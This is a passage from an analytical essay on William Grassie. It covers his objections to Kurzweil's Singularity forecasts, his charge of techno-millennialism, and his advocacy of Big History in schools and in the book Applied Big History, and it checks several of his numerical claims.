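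Kurzweil had anticipated the software objection. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he granted that without the right software, a computer as powerful as a brain would be just "an extremely fast calculator", but answered that knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. In a passage reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he added that software improves more slowly than hardware but its progress is also accelerating, and that engineers could learn how to build intelligence by reverse engineering.

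Events have favoured Kurzweil on this point, though developers did not need to copy the brain. They trained large networks on enormous amounts of data, and the networks learned methods that no programmer had written down. AI systems now also do some of the programming, so human skill at writing software no longer looks like a general barrier.

Grassie's point about cost has held up better. Training a larger network on more data takes more computing power and electricity, although the expense has not stopped progress.

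### Where growth stops

Grassie also argued that nothing grows for ever, and that the supply of energy alone would limit technology. An invented example shows why we can't tell from past growth when the limit will come. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles at every step. Another also starts at 1 and almost doubles at first, but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000, so that after *n* steps it is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 2⁻ⁿ). After five steps the quantities are 32 and 31, close enough that slightly inaccurate measurements would make them look like the same curve. After ten steps they are 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen they are 32,768 and 970.

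In his published reply, Kurzweil concedes that exponential trends reach a ceiling, but he expects computers to be far more capable than human brains before they get there. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doubts Kurzweil's forecasts, also says in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knows perfectly well that every exponential curve eventually levels off. The disagreement is about where the ceiling lies. Grassie gives a good reason to believe in a ceiling but doesn't say why it would be below the levels Kurzweil forecasts.

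### Copying a living cell

Grassie's main objection is biological: a brain is more than a network of neurons that a computer can count and simulate, because it is made of living cells, each with thousands of kinds of protein. He thinks it almost impossible to reproduce a brain well enough for the copy to function as a person. He adds that any simulation is only a model, since computers are logical in a way the world often is not. The figures in Szymański's account are unreliable (he reports 70,000 genes, when humans have about 20,000 that code for proteins), but the argument does not depend on them.

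Kurzweil answers that the brain "is not of infinite complexity". That is true, but a finite thing can still be too complicated to copy. Grassie is probably right about the difficulty if a mind depends on the chemistry inside each cell, but a much cruder copy might do if it depends only on the signals that neurons send one another. Biologists have begun to simulate whole cells, starting with a bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, whose life cycle a team led from Stanford simulated in 2012, but it has only 525 genes.

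The progress of AI is little evidence about any of this, because a program can write code without imitating a cell. It has not shown whether uploading, the proposed transfer of a human mind to a computer, is possible. Even on the transhumanist side of the book, Michael LaTorra doubted that it was. He argued that consciousness cannot be moved like an object, and that a computer with a person's memories might only simulate being conscious. Nor has AI shown whether radical life extension, the other half of Kurzweil's promise, is possible. The argument from cells is weaker there, since doctors can often repair a body that they could never build.

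### A religious hope?

In the title of his essay, Grassie also charges believers in the Singularity with millennialism, the expectation that a transformed and better age is about to begin. This expectation is known chiefly from religious movements. According to Žáčková, Grassie sees belief in the Singularity as essentially religious because its followers await a new age in which technology will make them nearly immortal. CDAMM's reference article *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* makes a similar comparison with postmillennialism, in which people bring about the better age gradually by their own efforts.

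The description suits Kurzweil well, but More less so. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil intends to leave instructions for robots to scan his frozen corpse and bring back a version of him if he dies before 2029. More defines transhumanism as continual improvement, and in his reply to Ihde he expected posthumans to have problems of their own.

Some transhumanists readily acknowledge that their movement resembles religion. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes describes it as a modern expression of ancient wishes to transform human life. Before the Enlightenment, Hughes writes, people could express those wishes only through religious millennialism, magical medicine and spiritual practices. A forecast's resemblance to a religious hope does not make it false. Medicine, for example, can now cure diseases that people once tried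 to cure with magic.

Grassie should agree, because he had told the reductionists that a scan of a physicist's brain cannot show whether the physics is true. By the same reasoning, the psychology of Kurzweil's followers cannot show whether the Singularity will happen. The comparison does give a reason to look for wishful thinking, especially when a forecaster hopes to be among those saved. The rest of the case against the Singularity depends on the technical objections.

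### "A post-human world"

Grassie gave a talk on transhumanism at Yale in September 2011, and in 2018 he took part in a roundtable at the Helix Center in New York. At Yale he told an audience of 20 that nobody could foresee or control human evolution, because everything from the climate to the global economy affects it. He repeated that cells are not machines. According to Yale Daily News' *Grassie talks transhumanism* (2011), he then said, "We are already living in a post-human world." He thought people who saw themselves this way would look more critically at the present. He said they should still invest in the future and in a vision guided by a deity.

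Grassie was returning to Haraway's cyborg, fifteen years after the Zygon article. The idea reasonably describes people who depend on machines every day, but it doesn't address what transhumanists mean by posthumans, who are beings that do not age or whose minds run on computers. Wearing glasses does not make someone posthuman in that sense. Grassie's appeal to unpredictability is also awkward for him, because if the future of human evolution is as open as he told the Yale audience, he cannot rule out Kurzweil's version of it.

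## Big History as a shared account of the world

At Yale, Grassie urged his audience to invest in a vision of the future. He had long believed that science supplied the material for such a vision and that someone needed to tell it as a story. He made this argument in his doctoral dissertation, then in proposals for schools, and from about 2011 as an advocate of Big History.

David Christian, a historian of Russia at Macquarie University in Sydney, began teaching Big History in 1989. In *What is Big History?*, he defines it as an attempt to understand the whole of the past, from just after the big bang to the present. Historians could not have done this a century ago. When H. G. Wells wrote a universal history after the First World War, he took his dates from written records and had none from before the first Olympiad in 776 BCE. In the 1950s, scientists learned to date rocks and remains by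 radioactive decay, and Clair Patterson used meteorites to put the age of the Earth at 4.56 billion years. Big bang cosmology, plate tectonics and modern Darwinism then gave astronomers, geologists and biologists their own histories. Christian combines these histories, starting at the big bang because there is plenty of speculation but not yet much evidence about what came before it.

Christian thinks "collective learning" drives human history. Language lets people pass on what they know so precisely that each generation can know more than the one before. He also calls Big History an origin story, the first for humanity as a whole. In his view, modern schools stopped teaching the old origin stories without replacing them, which left people with what the sociologist Émile Durkheim called anomie, a loss of place and meaning. Christian illustrates this loss with poems by Matthew Arnold and W.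 B. Yeats, but they show only how two poets felt, and the evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence for the chronology.

### From the dissertation to the classroom

Grassie called his 1994 dissertation *Reinventing Nature: Science Narratives as Myths for an Endangered Planet*. The title summarizes the position he has held ever since, that scientific accounts of nature can serve as myths and that the danger to the planet makes this urgent. Scholars of religion use "myth" for a story that tells people who they are and how they should live, whether or not it is true.

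By 2006 he had turned this idea into a proposal for schools. His ally was Ursula Goodenough, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis. That February, according to WashU's *Tell a story*, she complained that pupils heard about cells one day and atoms the next, and never learned how they were connected. She had helped review the science standards of all 50 states, and the reviewers approved only 19. She also taught her course "Epic of Evolution" to students who disliked science, and they reported that the larger story made them more interested and helped them master the concepts.

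In June, Grassie and Goodenough published "Teaching science as a rich narrative" in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A national assessment had just found that only 18 per cent of pupils in their last year of high school were proficient in science. They argued that disconnected facts bored pupils, and recommended teaching science as a story instead.

Grassie set out the full plan that December in *Teaching the History of Nature*, a paper he read in Bandung, Indonesia. He wrote it as a resolution for a school board to vote on, because supporters of intelligent design had drawn so much attention by taking proposals to local boards. Each school year would begin with cosmology, physics and astronomy and end with the human sciences. Science would take up 80 to 90 per cent of the course, and philosophical and religious questions the rest. Teachers would draw those questions from the science and leave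 scripture to other classes. Grassie hoped this would persuade religious Americans to support science teaching and publicly funded research.

Grassie proposed starting with team-taught university courses, where there is less bureaucracy, but he lacked the money for a pilot and there was little evidence that the plan would work. The reports from Goodenough's students cannot show that they learned more than they would have in an ordinary class, though they may well have enjoyed her course. The religious half of the plan was even more doubtful. Grassie himself cited a poll in which 53 per cent of Americans said God had created humans in their present form. These people object to the story's content, and a more gripping version might only annoy them more.

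### Metanexus takes up Big History

Grassie found that other people working on Big History were already doing much of what he had proposed, and with more money. In 2011 Bill Gates paid for the launch of the Big History Project, a free online syllabus for high schools. Metanexus, by then a small organisation in New York, held a symposium on teaching Big History, which Grassie opened with a short talk, *Big History, Big Problems, Big Questions*. The recordings in Metanexus' *Why Big History?* include Grassie on "the new narrative", Christian on what Big History is for, and Bob Bain on its prospects in American schools.

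On its website, the Metanexus Institute called Big History "the new scientific origin story" and blamed the fragmentation of knowledge for many of the threats facing humanity. The nuclear weapons that Grassie had campaigned against fit this theory poorly, because physicists, chemists and engineers built the first ones by combining their knowledge.

### Energy, information and complexity

Grassie's main work on the subject is *Applied Big History: A Guide for Entrepreneurs, Investors, and Other Living Things* (2018). Mitch Julis, a co-founder of the hedge fund Canyon Partners, wrote the foreword. The publisher says the book offers a framework that readers can use every day in their work and lives.

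An extract, *The Great Matrix of All Beings* (Grassie, 2018), appeared that summer in the Journal of Big History. It arranges everything in nature along ten scales: size, time, matter, energy, electromagnetism, sound, information, consciousness, culture and complexity. The patterns in energy, information and complexity matter most for business.

Grassie compares energy to money, while warning that the metaphor is "literally not true". Energy always spreads out and becomes less useful, but living things and economies can build order by capturing some of it as it spreads. To measure this, he uses the astronomer Eric Chaisson's ratio of the power flowing through a thing to its mass. Grassie says this ratio is about 5,000 times as high for a plant as for the sun, 20,000 times for a mammal, 75,000 times for a human brain and 250,000 times for modern civilisation.

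Grassie's claim that the human body scores 20,000 times as high as the sun conflicts with other figures in the same essay. He describes a 70-kilogram body running on 100 watts, or about 1.4 watts per kilogram. His figures for the sun, 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts and 1.9 × 10³⁰ kilograms, give about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, so the body's power per kilogram is about 7,000 times the sun's. The brain has 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses 20 per cent of its energy, so its power per kilogram should be ten times the body's, or about 70,000 times the sun's, which is close to what he says.

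A more serious problem is that the measure does not track complexity. A 100-watt light bulb weighing 30 grams uses more than 3,000 watts per kilogram, over 200 times as much as a brain. Grassie admits that the measure is crude and that science has no numerical scale for complexity. In *Big History and the Future of Humanity*, a review of a book by the Amsterdam scholar Fred Spier, Chialva called the measure "very problematic" and complained that Spier never clearly defined "Goldilocks conditions", the limits within which a complex thing can exist. Grassie uses that idea too. In his reply, *Book Review*, Spier restated his thesis that energy flows help us understand how complexity rises and declines. The light bulb does not contradict that thesis, since animals and cities do fall apart without energy, but the thesis does not provide a way to rank things by complexity.

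Grassie uses "information" to mean physical order, such as the sequence of units in DNA. He calls information that does something useful "ingenuity", and expects both to grow exponentially over evolution and human history. The amount of DNA in an organism is a poor measure of either. He notes that the marbled lungfish has 133 billion base pairs, more than forty times as many as a human.

Grassie's account of complexity depends on emergence, which he had already used in his argument about God. Stars made the heavier elements, chemistry made life possible, and animals with large brains developed language. He thinks economies developed in the same way.

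### Why companies need one another

Grassie applies big history to the limits of what a company can know. He borrows two terms from César Hidalgo, who wrote *Why Information Grows*. A "personbyte" is the most knowledge and know-how that one person can acquire, and a "firmbyte" is the most that one firm can. If, to use invented numbers, a firmbyte equaled 1,000 personbytes and building an airliner took 5,000, at least five companies would have to work together. Grassie concludes that complex products need networks of firms and long supply lines. An investor might take this as a reason to study a manufacturer's suppliers as carefully as the manufacturer.

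That is sensible advice, but it follows from the limits on what people and firms can learn, not from the history of the universe. Grassie reaches it through thermodynamics and DNA, but the argument would be just as good without them. Adam Smith explained in 1776, without knowing about either, why workers who divide up the job of making pins produce far more of them. Cosmic history also does not help with the difficult question of how much a particular company can handle before it needs a partner.

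Kirkus Reviews made the same objection to the whole book. The reviewer admired Grassie's prose and his caution about prediction, but could not see why an investor needed a primer on photosynthesis. The reviewer also quoted his concession that Big History "gives us little contextual insight" into what happens in any particular economic niche, which is where investors put their money.

Some of his other applications are more useful. Grassie estimates that an average three-bedroom house takes about 500 gigajoules of energy to build. A car takes 110 to build and uses 50 a year in fuel, so over ten years it uses more energy than the house took (610 gigajoules by these figures, though he gives 680). He also points out that cars and furnaces have become more efficient while total energy use has kept rising, because people drive farther and live in bigger houses. This matters to anyone who expects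 better engines to reduce the demand for fuel, though seeing it takes only some physics and two centuries of economic history.

The final chapter has sections on small bets, diversification and preparing for disasters. These strategies suit an investor who cannot predict the future, and they fit Grassie's doubts about forecasting human evolution. They fit less well with the "competitive edge" he promises, since advisers recommended diversification long before Big History existed.

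*Applied Big History* is the last title in lists of Grassie's books. He has discussed his work on a podcast since the book came out.

### Science, myth and converts

William Katerberg, a historian at Calvin College in Michigan, thinks Big History cannot avoid being a myth. Writing in the International Big History Association's *Origins* (2015), he uses the word for any narrative that gives people a meaningful sense of their place in time. Historians have to choose what to include and where to stop, and their values affect those choices. Big historians usually finish with humanity's power to ruin the planet, and often with a call to save it. Katerberg compares this to the Christian sequence of creation, fall and redemption. Big historians tend to retreat to the word "directionality" when people ask them whether the story is one of progress. Katerberg thinks even "emergence" carries a hint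 of purpose, because the idea has roots in older theories of evolution as progress.

Grassie rejects the medieval Great Chain of Being, which ranked everything from metals up to God. In his own matrix, he places humans in the middle of the scales for size and time but "off the chart" for energy, information, consciousness and complexity. Nobody can measure consciousness or complexity in numbers, so his ranking on those two scales is his own judgement.

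Katerberg has also compared big historians' accounts of discovering the subject to stories of religious conversion. One teacher, Tracy Sullivan, was proud to sound like "a Big History evangelist". But in 2014 four members of the association complained that speakers were using its conference to promote spiritual agendas, and suggested a separate track for spiritual interpretation. Katerberg would rather have members argue openly about the values in the story, since he doesn't think they can remove them.

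In *How Big History Could Change the World for the Better*, Bohan (2019) argues that the Big History story is a good way to spread scientific knowledge, because most people will never become scientists but nearly everyone likes stories. Bohan taught the subject with Christian at Macquarie in 2016 and 2017, mostly to humanities students, many of whom could not explain natural selection. After thirteen weeks, many wrote that their worldview had changed. Bohan thinks the story can stay accurate if tutors present the evidence for each theory and point out the gaps, such as how life began.

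Bohan admits that data on the social effects of these courses are conspicuously lacking. The feedback forms do not settle the dispute with Katerberg, because a convert would also report a changed worldview. The claim about accuracy is stronger, but it depends on other people checking the work. Grassie writes that lifting a kilogram by one metre takes one joule, but it takes nearly ten. He also writes that if the sun were a beach ball one metre wide, the nearest star would be 6,609 kilometres away, but the correct figure is about 28,500. A physicist would catch these errors at once, which supports Christian's view that a good Big History has to be the work of thousands of people.

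Grassie agrees with Bohan that the story is useful and that the science must be right. But Bohan wants the story to promote reason over "magic, myth and mysticism", while Grassie says that understanding the matrix gives "a kind of instant mystical experience". Reviewing an illustrated Big History textbook for the Metanexus Institute, he gave it a place beside "the other sacred books in my library". Like Katerberg, he is comfortable with myth. He proposes that everyone learn the same science and that each tradition interpret it, which resembles his "bottom up" approach to religion.

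A Quaker, a Buddhist and an atheist can all agree on facts such as the age of the Earth. But Grassie wanted a myth in 1994 because an endangered planet needed guidance, and that guidance comes from interpretations of the facts, on which they may not agree at all. Even the shared part has opponents. Katerberg cites Stephen Beale, a Catholic journalist who was baffled that some Catholic schools had adopted the Big History curriculum. Beale objected to the outlook of the whole course, which he thought marginalized God, rather than to any single unit on astronomy or biology.
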